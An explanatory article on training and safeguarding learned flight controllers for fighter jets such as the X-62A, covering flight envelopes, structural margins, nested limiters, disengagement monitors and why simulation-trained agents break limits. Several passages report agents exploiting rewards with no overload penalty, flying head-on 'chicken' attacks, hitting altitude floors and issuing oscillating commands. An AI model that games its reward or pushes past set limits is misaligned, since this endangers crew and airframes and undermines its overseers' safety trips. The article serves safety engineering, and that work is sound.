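# Keeping AI flight controllers within an aircraft's limits: training, safeguards and clearance for live flight

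## What a flight envelope is and how a learned controller flies an aircraft

A flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, altitude, load factor and angle of attack in which an aircraft may fly. Outside it, the wing may stop producing enough lift, or the loads may injure the crew or damage the airframe. Human pilots train to stay inside the envelope, and in modern fighters a computer helps them. Some fighters now also fly under learned controllers, or agents. These are neural networks that turn the aircraft's measured state into flight commands, and engineers train them instead of writing their rules by hand.

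The first agents to fly a full-size fighter came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their software into a modified F-16 in early December 2022, less than three years after their algorithms had begun flying simulated F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 test flights that month. By 2026, the same jet had flown 27 interceptions across eight flights, with an agent using live infrared data to steer towards an airborne target (DefenseScoop, 2026). AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that, alongside those flights, engineers evaluated safety rules meant to stop a third-party agent from exceeding limits that operators had set.

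That jet is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16D at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it fly like other aircraft or pass control to an agent while a safety pilot sits ready to take over. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, flew under AI control with the help of algorithms first flown on the X-62A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. The VENOM F-16s are six standard fighters that the Air Force is converting into testbeds. DARPA (2026) describes them as having a switch between human and AI control.

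### Load factor, stall and the edges of the envelope

Load factor is lift divided by weight, and pilots quote it in g. In straight and level flight lift equals weight, so the load factor is 1 g. In a level turn the wing must also pull the aircraft round, which takes more lift. At bank angle φ the load factor in a level turn is 1/cos φ, or 2 g at 60 degrees and 4 g at about 75 degrees. The radius of the turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is speed and g is here the acceleration due to gravity. At 550 miles an hour the radius is about 3.6 km in a 2 g turn and 1.6 km in a 4 g turn. Tight turns help win dogfights, so training for a dogfight pushes an agent towards high load factors.

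At 4 g the wings carry four times the aircraft's weight, and the pilot feels four times as heavy. The pilot's body may reach its limit before the aircraft's structure does. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), who tested protective software on the X-62A, note in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that excessive loads can sometimes make a pilot lose consciousness.

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the nose's angle to the horizon. A sinking aircraft can have its nose on the horizon and still meet the air at a steep angle. Over the normal range, a larger angle of attack gives more lift. Past a critical angle, the air stops following the wing's upper surface, lift falls and the wing stalls. Because a stall depends on this angle and not just speed, a pilot can stall a wing well above its level-flight stalling speed by pulling back too hard on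 the controls.

Engineers draw the envelope's limits on speed and load factor in a V-n diagram for one weight and one altitude, with speed along the bottom and load factor up the side. The left edge is a curve that marks the stall. It rises because lift at a given angle of attack grows with the square of speed, and so does the greatest load factor the wing can produce. Ignoring the effects of very high speed on the airflow, a jet that can only just support its own weight at 120 knots can reach 4 g at 240 knots and 9 g at 360 knots. The top edge is a flat line at the highest load factor that the designers allow the structure to bear in service. A similar but shallower boundary lies below zero, where lift acts towards the aircraft's belly. On the right, a vertical line marks the maximum permitted speed, beyond which air pressure and vibration could damage the airframe.

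The stall curve meets the flat top at a speed called the corner speed. Below it, pulling too hard stalls the wing before it overloads the structure. Above it, the wing can produce enough lift to exceed the structural limit before it stalls. A controller that obeys only a g limit can therefore stall the aircraft at low speed, and one that obeys only an angle-of-attack limit can overstress it at high speed. The envelope's edges also move as the aircraft burns fuel or changes altitude.

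### Between the stick and the control surfaces

An aircraft manoeuvres by moving hinged or pivoting surfaces: the elevator or horizontal tail for pitch, the ailerons for roll and the rudder for yaw. In older aircraft, cables and rods connect these surfaces to the cockpit. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which compares the pilot's demand with the sensor readings and keeps adjusting the surfaces until the aircraft's response matches that demand.

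The F-16 depends on its flight control system for stability. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that its designers gave it relaxed static stability to improve manoeuvrability, so the bare airframe does not return to steady flight after a disturbance. Search repeats a common saying that the pilot does not fly the F-16 directly but provides a "request".

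A computer that receives requests can also reduce them. The computers in production fighters already limit load factor and angle of attack, so a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets only as much of either as the control laws allow. Envelope protection is any function that stops an aircraft from leaving its envelope, whether a person or a program is flying.

On the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues had their software issue two commands, one for load factor and one for roll rate. A Lockheed Martin module turned the load-factor command into a pitch-rate command, and lower layers of the control system then worked out how far to deflect each surface. Roll-rate commands went to those lower layers directly. The aircraft takes a moment to respond, and the team modelled the delay with a simple equation:

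dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

N is the actual load factor, u the commanded one and τ a time constant. The larger the gap between N and u, the faster it closes. If τ were half a second, the load factor would complete about 63 per cent of a sudden change in command within the first half second. A system that follows this equation never overshoots, so capping the command also caps the load factor.

In flights of the real jet in September 2024, the team limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g and told a human pilot to pull hard for much more. The software never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load factor lagged slightly behind the command and overshot the limits by fractions of a g. A test team therefore has to set its cap below the load factor the aircraft must never exceed.

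### What the learned controller does

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The agent takes an action in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. This takes thousands to millions of simulated interactions, according to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*. The result is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. The method they assume trains an actor network, which chooses the action, alongside a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow. Only the actor is needed to fly the aircraft.

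In 2020 DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest, to prepare for ACE. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that took second place and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five fights to none. The simulator could supply the aircraft's position, velocity, acceleration, attitude, angle of attack, fuel and thrust, along with the opponent's position and motion. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent sent aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs to a model of the F-16's flight control system. It had three specialised policies, each a network with a single hidden layer of 12,288 neurons, and a fourth policy that chose which one flew at any moment.

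The contest's reward counted only damage to the opponent, which an agent scored by holding the other aircraft in a narrow cone 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. It had no term for smooth flight, strain on the airframe or strain on a pilot (there was none aboard). The team added its own rewards because an untrained agent almost never hits so narrow a target by chance. Designers who want an agent to stay within a flight envelope have to build that goal into its training too.

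Designers choose what the agent commands. According to Search, the ACE agents had the pilot's controls (stick, rudder and throttle), and an agent is unlikely to succeed if it controls the surfaces directly. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated X-62A flown by a network trained with reinforcement learning. The network only had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed with the wings level, and it did so by commanding throttle, roll rate and load factor. Such commands make limits easier to apply, since a safeguard can compare a load-factor command directly with a load-factor limit. The human pilot in Singletary and colleagues' work commanded pitch rate, so they had to convert each input into a load factor before their software could check it.

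The rate of these exchanges also matters, because an agent that receives data less often in flight than it did in training acts on older information about the aircraft. At 550 miles an hour, an aircraft covers about five metres in a fiftieth of a second. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy for a small fixed-wing interceptor that was trained on 40 to 50 updates a second, although the developers' earlier flight tests had delivered telemetry at only 10 to 20.

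Developers normally freeze the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before the aircraft takes off. The agent then stops learning, so the network that flies is the one the team tested. NASA and Boeing tried the alternative between 2006 and 2008, flying a modified F-15B with a network that kept adapting in the air, as Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*. The network improved pitch control when the team simulated structural damage. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations that the pilot's corrections helped to sustain. Freezing the weights gives up the chance of adapting to damage in flight, and it does not make the agent's behaviour safe in conditions that neither training nor testing covered.

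### Three places where a limit can act

Designers can build a limit into training by subtracting reward when the simulated aircraft nears an edge of the envelope, or by ending the simulated flight when it crosses one, which cuts off any further reward. Hobbs and colleagues propose using the test aircraft's safety thresholds as these end conditions. They also propose softer preferences, such as avoiding abrupt high-g turns when the agent's aircraft is 100 to 300 feet from the one it is joining in formation. These methods shape what the agent tends to do, but they don't enforce the limit once the weights are frozen, and an unfamiliar situation can still lead the agent to issue a command that breaks it.

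Software between the agent and the flight controls can also enforce limits by changing the agent's commands. The simplest version is a command limiter, which clips each command to a fixed minimum and maximum, as in the 4 g test. A safety filter predicts whether a command would take the aircraft out of a safe set of states and, if so, changes it just enough to prevent that. Both work regardless of what the agent has learned, but they depend on how well their designers understood the aircraft's response. That response can be hard to predict when a manoeuvre combines pitch and roll. In simulations for *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024), adding a roll command to a pitch command caused oscillations in angle of attack and load factor. The protection system being tested, which was developed with reinforcement learning, handled all but two of the combined commands.

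Finally, a monitor can disengage the agent. It tracks measured values such as angle of attack and airspeed, and when one reaches its threshold, it hands control to a backup controller or a pilot, as the X-62A's safety system does. The monitor can do this without identifying why the agent went wrong. But its thresholds must be set some distance inside the envelope's limits, because the aircraft is already moving towards them at the handover, and the backup controller or pilot must be able to take over. Each disengagement also ends the test in progress.

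These limits have to be set one inside another. If a limiter allowed 5 g and the monitor also tripped at 5 g, an overshoot of a few tenths of a g would disconnect the agent in every hard turn. Hobbs and colleagues require the command-level safeguard to work inside the monitor's thresholds, but do not specify how much buffer that takes. The VENOM aircraft may have a further layer of limits. DARPA's programme manager has said that the conversion does not change the jet's core software, which suggests that the F-16's production limits remain in force below the agent.

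### A person on board

In May 2024 an agent flew the X-62A with the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, in the cockpit. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that the X-62A made rapid manoeuvres at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet nearby. An agent's mistake on an uncrewed XQ-58A can destroy the aircraft and endanger people below or in other aircraft. On a crewed jet, the acceleration from a mistake can also injure or kill someone on board, even without a crash.

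Having a crew aboard therefore narrows the envelope. Hobbs and colleagues list as a hazard any manoeuvre aggressive enough to harm the safety pilot or break a structural limit. They also require the safeguard's corrections to stay within what a pilot's body can tolerate, though only during the flight test if the system is eventually meant for uncrewed aircraft. An agent meant for a drone may be tested under tighter limits than it will have in service, so those flights don't test the rest of its range.

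The safety pilot is also the last safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of consciousness under g, distraction and disorientation among the ways a pilot's capabilities can fail. A violent pull by the agent could disable the one person there to disconnect it, so the load-factor limit has to hold without depending on the pilot's reactions.

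## Setting the limits the controller must obey

The load factor that an agent may command depends on a chain of decisions that starts with the strength of the airframe. Structural engineers begin with limit loads, which the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines as "the maximum loads to be expected in service". The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1530C(USAF)*, a standard for aircraft structures, includes loads from authorised flying, maintenance and system failures that the aircraft should survive. An agent that issues a bad command and then hands over to a pilot seems to be one of these system failures. If so, the loads must stay within limit load throughout the episode, including the recovery.

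Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, usually 1.5. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2008), an older version of the rules for small aeroplanes, required a structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. With a factor of 1.5, a fighter limited to 9 g at a certain weight has an ultimate load factor of 13.5 g at that weight. Between 9 g and 13.5 g, its structure should not fail but may bend permanently.

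That extra half is not room for the controller to make errors. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the figure to experience. Designers in the 1920s used a nominal factor of 2. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934, by which time aircraft with roughly that margin were flying safely. According to the paper, the factor covers accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending these cause, and parts slightly thinner than the stress analysis assumed, but not mistakes in the analysis or variation in materials. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint USAF/USN Methodology to Establish the Aircraft Allowable Load Limit* (2022) includes those too. Either way, an agent that exceeds limit load is using margin that other uncertainties may already have used up. The aircraft may also have to be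 grounded for a damage inspection.

On a new military aircraft's first flight, the Air Force and Navy permit only a fraction of its full limit load, depending on what engineers have tested. The right-hand column below shows the resulting load factors for an aircraft with a 9 g limit, assuming that load rises in proportion to load factor.

| What engineers have done | Permitted share of limit load | Equivalent for a 9 g design |
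|---|---|---|
| No strength test of the whole airframe | 40% | 3.6 g |
| Loaded a ground specimen to 1.5 times limit load | 64% | 5.8 g |
| The same, and fitted calibrated sensors that monitor loads in flight | 80% | 7.2 g |
| The same, and confirmed the predicted loads in flight tests | 100% | 9 g |

These fractions are low because errors in predicted load and strength compound. The U.S. Air Force estimates that a 20 per cent error in predicted loads can raise the probability of structural failure by a factor of about 30 to 300. If engineers have also misjudged strength by 15 per cent, the factor can be 300 to 24,000. The F-16s that carry agents are a type that has been in service for decades, but the designers of a new drone may have to start near the top of the table, however capable its agent is.

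### Why one aircraft has several g limits

Load factor is only a stand-in for the force on the wing, which also depends on the aircraft's weight. A 9-tonne aircraft at 9 g needs as much lift as a 12-tonne aircraft at 6.75 g. This scaling is rough because the position of the weight also matters. Fuel inside the wing partly offsets the upward bending, while a bomb under the wing pulls on the point where it is attached.

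Heavy stores can also make an aircraft harder to control. A former F-16 programme manager told a Flight Test Safety Committee workshop about a pilot on a low-level mission, carrying heavy stores under the wings, who pitched up and rolled towards defending fighters. The aircraft went out of control and the pilot ejected safely. F-16s were then fitted with a cockpit switch that lowers the limits on angle of attack and load factor for such loads. With an agent in control, someone still has to make sure the limits match what the aircraft is carrying.

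Rolling lowers the limit again. The ailerons add lift on one wing and remove it from the other, so one wing can carry well over half the load while the load factor at the aircraft's centre stays the same. The *Airworthiness Standards* for airliners in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) treat symmetric manoeuvres, rolling and yaw as separate load cases. If a team allowed two-thirds of the symmetric limit during a roll, an aircraft with a 9 g symmetric limit could pull only 6 g while rolling. The team would have to write this as a combined limit, because separate caps on load factor and roll rate would let the agent command the maximum of both at once.

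Manoeuvres below limit load can still damage the airframe, because repeated loads grow cracks in metal even when no single load would break it. The Air Force standard therefore has separate criteria for durability and for damage tolerance, the ability to carry load with a crack present. In aluminium, crack growth rises with roughly the third or fourth power of the stress range. If stress is proportional to load factor, a turn that goes from 1 g to 7 g and back does 8 to 16 times as much damage as one that goes from 1 g to 4 g. An agent rewarded only for winning may pull to its load-factor cap in every turn. To reduce the damage, a team can lower the cap or limit the number of high-g turns per flight.

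### Angle of attack, speed and the crew

Engineers set the F-16's angle-of-attack limit below the angle at which the aircraft became hard to control. The programme manager recalled that in flight tests the jet lost its natural tendency to point into the airflow at about 29 degrees. Beyond that it could swing sideways out of control, so the team set the limiter at about 25 degrees for flight at 1 g. The permitted angle is smaller at higher load factors. The computer also reduces the maximum roll rate, normally 300 degrees a second, when the angle of attack exceeds 15 degrees. When the test team deliberately flew to higher angles, one aircraft settled into a deep stall, a nearly stable condition in which the controls could not bring the nose down, and the pilot had to use a recovery parachute.

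The right limit also depends on speed. In 1993 and 1994, the aircraft that is now the X-62A flew with a nozzle that could redirect its thrust, which let it reach very high angles of attack. Lockheed's engineers designed its control laws to blend back to the standard F-16 laws above 300 knots, because load-factor limits ruled out such angles above 350 knots.

Leaving a variable without a limit can also cause problems. In the X-62A flights of September 2024, Singletary and colleagues set limits on load factor, altitude and position. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the team suggested adding limits on angle of attack and pitch angle. A hard turn slows an aircraft because high lift brings high drag.

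How fast g builds up affects the crew, as does its peak. An F-16 pilot's account in Twin & Turbine (2022) calls this onset rate a major factor in whether a pilot blacks out. The body raises blood pressure in response to g, but with a delay, during which pilots rely on a g-suit and physical preparation. A safety pilot who isn't holding the stick gets less warning of a pull and has less time to prepare. A team can therefore limit how fast an agent's g command rises as well as its maximum.

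### Envelopes inside envelopes

On the X-62A, the resulting limits are nested. The outermost is the strength of the structure. The second is the F-16's production limiter, which allows up to 9 g. The third is the smaller envelope of the variable-stability system, the test computers through which an experiment flies the jet. *VISTA*, a briefing on the aircraft (Thurling and Landers, 2001), lists this system's load-factor limits as +6.8 and −2.44 g. The innermost is the agent's own envelope, which the test team chooses to suit the day's experiment. One of the briefing's cockpit displays shows a configuration with limits of +6 and −2 g.

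The 2001 figures may still apply, because The Air Current reports that the Air Force left the jet's core system of safety trips unchanged when it upgraded the computers in 2022. But some of the more than 200 limits that system monitors can change between configurations, so the report does not confirm that the limit is still 6.8 g. Judging a particular flight would require the limits loaded for that flight.

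Load factor is only one of the monitored quantities. Others that Hobbs and colleagues mention include sideslip (the angle at which air meets the nose from the side), airspeed, roll rate, and the position and speed of each control surface. A surface that moves too fast or too far can overload its hinges even when the aircraft's load factor is modest. An agent that makes rapid, jerky control inputs could therefore exceed such a limit in level flight.

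The gap between the test system's envelope and the F-16's own gives the safety pilot room to recover. Hobbs and colleagues explain that disengaging the system returns the jet to its normal F-16 flying qualities but leaves the pilot with whatever speed, attitude and load factor the experiment had reached.

### How much room an overshoot needs

How far inside 6.8 g should the agent's cap be? The answer depends on how the aircraft responds to a sudden command. The simple delay model in the previous section cannot overshoot, but the real jet did, so a margin needs a model with some springiness:

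d²N/dt² + 2ζω dN/dt + ω²N = ω²u

As before, N is the actual load factor and u the commanded one. The natural frequency ω sets how quickly the aircraft responds, and the damping ratio ζ sets how strongly the motion dies away. After a sudden step in the command, and for ζ between 0 and 1, the response passes its target by this fraction of the step:

M = e^(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

For a damping ratio of 0.7, the overshoot M is about 4.6 per cent of the step. Suppose the agent is flying level at 1 g and suddenly commands 6.5 g. The step is 5.5 g, the overshoot is about 0.25 g, and the load factor peaks near 6.75 g. That is just under 6.8 g, so the test system stays engaged.

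Only 0.05 g of margin is left, though, and small changes use it up. If the agent goes from −1 g to 6.5 g, the step grows to 7.5 g and the peak to about 6.85 g. If the damping ratio is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the overshoot doubles to about 9.5 per cent, and even the step from 1 g peaks at about 7.0 g. Allowing for both changes lowers the cap to about 6.1 g, and gusts and sensor errors would lower it further.

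A team can recover some of this room by limiting how fast the command rises, which reduces both the overshoot and the strain on the crew. The jet slightly exceeded the 4 g cap set by Singletary and colleagues, who suggest either adding margin to the command limit or using a more detailed model of the response and limiting the load factor itself. The second option permits harder turns but depends on the model being right.

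### Floors, boundaries and other aircraft

Many limits are unrelated to the aircraft's strength. For example, flight tests take place in a block of airspace with minimum and maximum altitudes, and the minimum needs a margin for the height an aircraft loses while it recovers.

Take a jet in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres a second. It is descending at 125 metres a second, so if two seconds pass before the recovery starts, it loses 250 metres. It then pulls out along a curve, and a common approximation for the radius is

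R = V²/(g(n − 1))

V is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load factor. The formula subtracts 1 because gravity cancels 1 g of the pull at the bottom of the curve. At 5 g the radius is about 1,590 metres. The height lost is R(1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres, which brings the total to roughly 460 metres.

This assumes constant speed, level wings and an instant 5 g. A jet that is inverted when the recovery begins must first roll upright, which uses part of the two seconds or adds to them. In a shallow dive, the jet loses more height during the delay than during the pull-out, so a faster handover helps more than a harder pull. In a 60-degree dive, the jet loses far more height with the same delay and pull, about 1,200 metres. A fixed floor is therefore safe only if the team also limits the dive angle, or if the software continuously calculates the height needed.

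In their altitude test, Singletary and colleagues used a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. A reserve of 460 metres, or about 1,500 feet, would take up more than a third of that band. They could let the aircraft fly down to the floor because the floor was thousands of feet above the ground.

The sides of the block work the same way. A geofence is a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross, and Hobbs and colleagues give the test ranges above Edwards as an example. A jet flying straight towards the fence at 250 metres a second covers 500 metres in two seconds. It then needs about 1,650 metres to turn parallel to the fence in a level 4 g turn, so the agent may have to start turning more than two kilometres away.

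Other aircraft are harder to allow for because they move. In the human-versus-AI dogfights that DARPA's ACE programme flew in 2023, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the gap in a little over a second. A rule that only required 2,000 feet of separation would act too late for two jets on a collision course. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about formation flight, where a wingman can be at a permitted distance and still be closing too fast to avoid a collision. The limit has to account for closing speed and how hard each aircraft can turn.

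Pilots who fly close together also follow training rules, some of which are hard to express as a fixed boundary. Hobbs and colleagues propose that an agent joining another jet in formation should, within 500 feet, stay behind the leader's tail and no higher than the leader, so that the safety pilot can keep the other aircraft in sight. It should also avoid the leader's jet wash, the disturbed air behind the engine. They class these rules as soft constraints. Crossing the wash quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can wear the aircraft or cause a loss of control. For such a rule, the time an agent spends in violation is more informative to a test team than the number of violations. People handle other conditions. Under the same plan, flights happen only in daylight and good visibility, and the safety pilot takes over if an unexpected aircraft comes near.

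### Wide limits or narrow ones

Narrow limits are easiest to justify when nobody yet trusts the software. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test of the agents was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. He gave much of the credit to the safety trips. The trips also let developers change the software quickly. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the ACE team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. The team could hardly have done so if each new version had needed the proof that engineers require of an ordinary flight control system.

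There is also a good case for wide limits, since tests capped at 4 g give little evidence about how an agent would behave at 7 g. The F-16 programme manager, who later flew Airbus aircraft, said that an airliner's limits must leave the pilot able to manoeuvre, and that their designers must expect some overshoot when a pilot pushes against them. Tight limits can also hide a fault in the agent, because if the safeguards correct it in every turn, the flight data are more a record of how the safeguards behave than of how the agent does.

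A badly chosen limit usually shows up in the records. If it is too close to normal flying, the test system repeatedly disengages during manoeuvres that posed no danger, and the team finishes with half its test points unflown. A safeguard that acts too early causes a similar problem. Singletary and colleagues found that theirs began to take control relatively far from the altitude floor, and listed this as something to improve.

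A limit that is too wide is harder to spot, because nothing interrupts the flight until there is too little margin left for the recovery. Gray describes a moment after each safety trip when things still seem to be going badly, before they slowly improve. During that moment, the aircraft keeps moving further past the limit. A careful team records the worst load factor, angle of attack and altitude after every disengagement, and compares them with the next envelope out. If a trip at 6.8 g were followed by a peak of 8.5 g, the aircraft would have used more than three-quarters of the margin between the trip and the 9 g limiter, and the trip would be set too high even though nothing had broken.

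Teams usually start with narrow limits and widen them in steps. The U.S. Air Force requires this for structural loads, and allows each increase only after the flight data from the last step meet agreed criteria. The ACE pilots likewise started with defensive manoeuvres before letting the agents attack nose to nose. Teams have to recalculate the other margins at each step because the limits affect one another. In the 30-degree dive above, raising the cap from 4 g to 6 g cuts the height lost in the pull-out from about 280 metres to 170, but leaves the agent much closer to the 6.8 g trip threshold.

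## Why agents trained in simulation exceed the real aircraft's limits

The agents in DARPA's ACE programme learned to dogfight in simulations that lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane", the programme's manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, told reporters in April 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The team added such rules before live flight, and Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. Hefron's account includes no load factors, so it doesn't show how often or by how much the simulated jets exceeded their structural limits. But agents trained by reinforcement learning would probably exceed those limits unless something else in the simulator stopped them.

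### What an agent gains by pulling too hard

If the simulator subtracts no reward for a load that would bend a real wing, that load is free, and in a dogfight it is also useful. In a level turn, the aircraft's heading changes at

turn rate = g√(n² − 1)/V

in radians per second, where n is the load factor, V the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres a second, a jet turns at about 20 degrees a second at 9 g and 27 at 12 g. A half-turn takes 9.0 seconds at 9 g but only 6.7 at 12 g, so the jet that pulls harder can point its nose at its opponent more than two seconds sooner.

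Those two seconds matter a great deal in training because earlier rewards count for more. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent for the AlphaDogfight Trials, discounted future reward by 1 per cent per step, and the policies that flew the aircraft took 50 steps a second. At that rate, taking a shot 2.3 seconds sooner roughly triples its value at the start of the turn. Penalties shrink in the same way, and one that is ten seconds away keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight. A designer who penalised structural damage only at the end of a five-minute fight would therefore hardly change how the agent flew in the middle of it.

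The simulated physics does penalize hard turns in one way, by increasing drag. Part of an aircraft's drag grows with roughly the square of its lift, so that part is about 1.8 times as high at 12 g as at 9 g, and the jet loses speed faster. The lost speed may discourage an agent from making long 12 g turns, but not a brief one that ends in a shot. On a real airframe with a 9 g limit, even the brief turn would exceed the limit load by a third.

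A production F-16's flight computer caps load factor at 9 g. If a simulator includes that cap, an agent can learn to pull the stick fully back in every hard turn and rely on the computer to limit the load, as a human F-16 pilot can. The agent can then exceed limits that the computer doesn't enforce, such as the lower structural limit during a roll or the X-62A's 6.8 g test limit. A new drone may not have a well-tested limiter.

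### A missing cost, a wrong model or a missing rule

Some broken limits come from the simulation-to-flight gap, the difference between how an agent behaves in the simulator and in the real aircraft. But an agent can also break a limit while flying exactly as it did in training. The cause may be a missing penalty, a wrong model or a missing rule, and each needs a different fix.

If a simulator doesn't model structural damage, the simulated aircraft can respond realistically to a 12 g command and remain unharmed. The simulated F-16 in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accepts load-factor commands from −10 to 15 g, which goes beyond the ultimate load of an aircraft designed for 9 g. *TempFuser* (2023) describes an F-16 agent trained in a commercial flight simulator. Each fight ended when an aircraft flew too low, collided with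 the other or ran out of life, or after 9,000 time steps. Overload was not a separate condition for ending a fight. These choices do no harm while the agent stays in the simulator. Fatigue is harder to include than a single overload because every simulated fight starts with a fresh aircraft.

If the simulator's model of the aircraft is wrong, the real aircraft responds differently from the simulated one. Suppose an F-16's tail can move at up to 60 degrees a second and the agent acts 50 times a second. Moving the tail from 10 degrees one way to 10 degrees the other then takes at least a third of a second, or about 17 of the agent's steps. In a simulator with no rate limit or lag, the tail gets there at once. An agent trained in that simulator may start its corrections too late in real flight and make the aircraft overshoot.

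Simulators lack good data for high angles of attack. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control* therefore halts the simulation whenever the angle of attack or sideslip leaves the range in which the F-16 model is valid. Otherwise, the simulator would keep computing the aircraft's motion outside that range, and an agent could learn a manoeuvre that works only because the results are wrong.

Sensors are another source of error. The AlphaDogfight simulator supplied measurements with no noise. When Pope and colleagues ran their agent's network on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about a millionth. Compounded 50 times per simulated second, that difference was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss, and real sensor errors are much larger. Search points out that even in the ACE flights, the agents received the opponent's state directly instead of working it out from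 the jet's own sensors. The VENOM programme plans to use operational sensors, which can lose a target or raise false alarms, so its simulators will have to reproduce those errors too.

If training leaves out a rule, an agent can keep the aircraft within every load and angle limit and still fly too low or too close to another jet. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that trust in the ACE agents meant compliance with the "well-codified norms" that human pilots learn. Nothing trains an agent to follow a norm that is missing from both its reward and its simulator.

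### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether an agent could learn close-range air combat. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and the practice opponents. The simplest opponent flew straight and level, and the most advanced had trained against earlier copies of itself. Eight teams flew against the laboratory's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and against each other in May.

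In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Like Lockheed's agent, Heron's beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, mostly with quick kills at the merge, when two approaching aircraft meet. The pilot survived the early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, but still lost.

Heron's agent won by facing its opponents and shooting, a tactic that fighter pilots don't typically use, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the other teams. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) likened the contest to "playing chicken". The scoring helps explain the tactic. Damage per second rose steadily as the range fell from 3,000 feet to 500, so a shot from 1,000 feet scored four times as fast as one from 2,500. The score didn't depend on which side of the opponent the shot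 came from. Two of the Lockheed agent's three flying policies were trained with rewards that also ignored this angle, and Pope and colleagues report that these policies learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

Two jets approaching head-on at 250 metres a second each cross that whole scoring zone in about 1.5 seconds and, if neither turns, collide 0.3 seconds later. Pope and colleagues do not include collision in their list of ways a fight could end. They noticed that their agent tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while Heron's kept closing in. They suspect their agent did this because of a training shortcut. They had given each simulated aircraft ten times its normal health, which made an immediate kill less valuable than a good position for the next pass.

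The contest did enforce an altitude floor of 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that dropped below it lost the fight. Lockheed's team added its own penalty, which was almost zero at 1,400 feet and close to its maximum at 1,200. The penalty may have made violations rare, but it didn't eliminate them. Across 13 versions of the agent and 3,900 evaluation fights, the agents lost 30 times by hitting the floor, though the version the team submitted never did so in its 300 fights.

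The published accounts are less clear about load factor. The contest's F-16 model ran in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. JSBSim's notes on its F-16 cite NASA wind-tunnel data from 1979 and list the aircraft's dimensions, but contain nothing on structural strength. The contest's reward didn't account for strain either. However, Pope and colleagues don't report whether the model's flight control system capped load factor, as the real aircraft's does. The trials are therefore good evidence that agents faced no penalty for overloading the simulated aircraft, but they don't show that any agent pulled more than 9 g.

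The human pilot didn't feel the loads either, because he flew on the ground in a virtual-reality headset that showed load factor as a number. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents won with some unrealistic advantages, such as perfect information about both aircraft, although they designed the pilot's display to give him matching information.

### Rapid, oscillating commands

Learned controllers often issue commands that jump back and forth many times a second. Simulated actuators can follow such commands indefinitely, because they don't heat up or wear out.

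Agents can learn abrupt control even when the physics is simple. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained on a problem with no noise or complex dynamics. Each agent observed the gap between a value and its target, and the best action was to close the gap. Instead, the agents learned to act almost like an on-off switch, pushing hard in one direction, overshooting, then pushing hard back. The paper also reports that networks are more prone to this when they act much faster than the system responds. That is the case for a fighter agent that acts 50 times a second on an aircraft that takes a good part of a second to respond.

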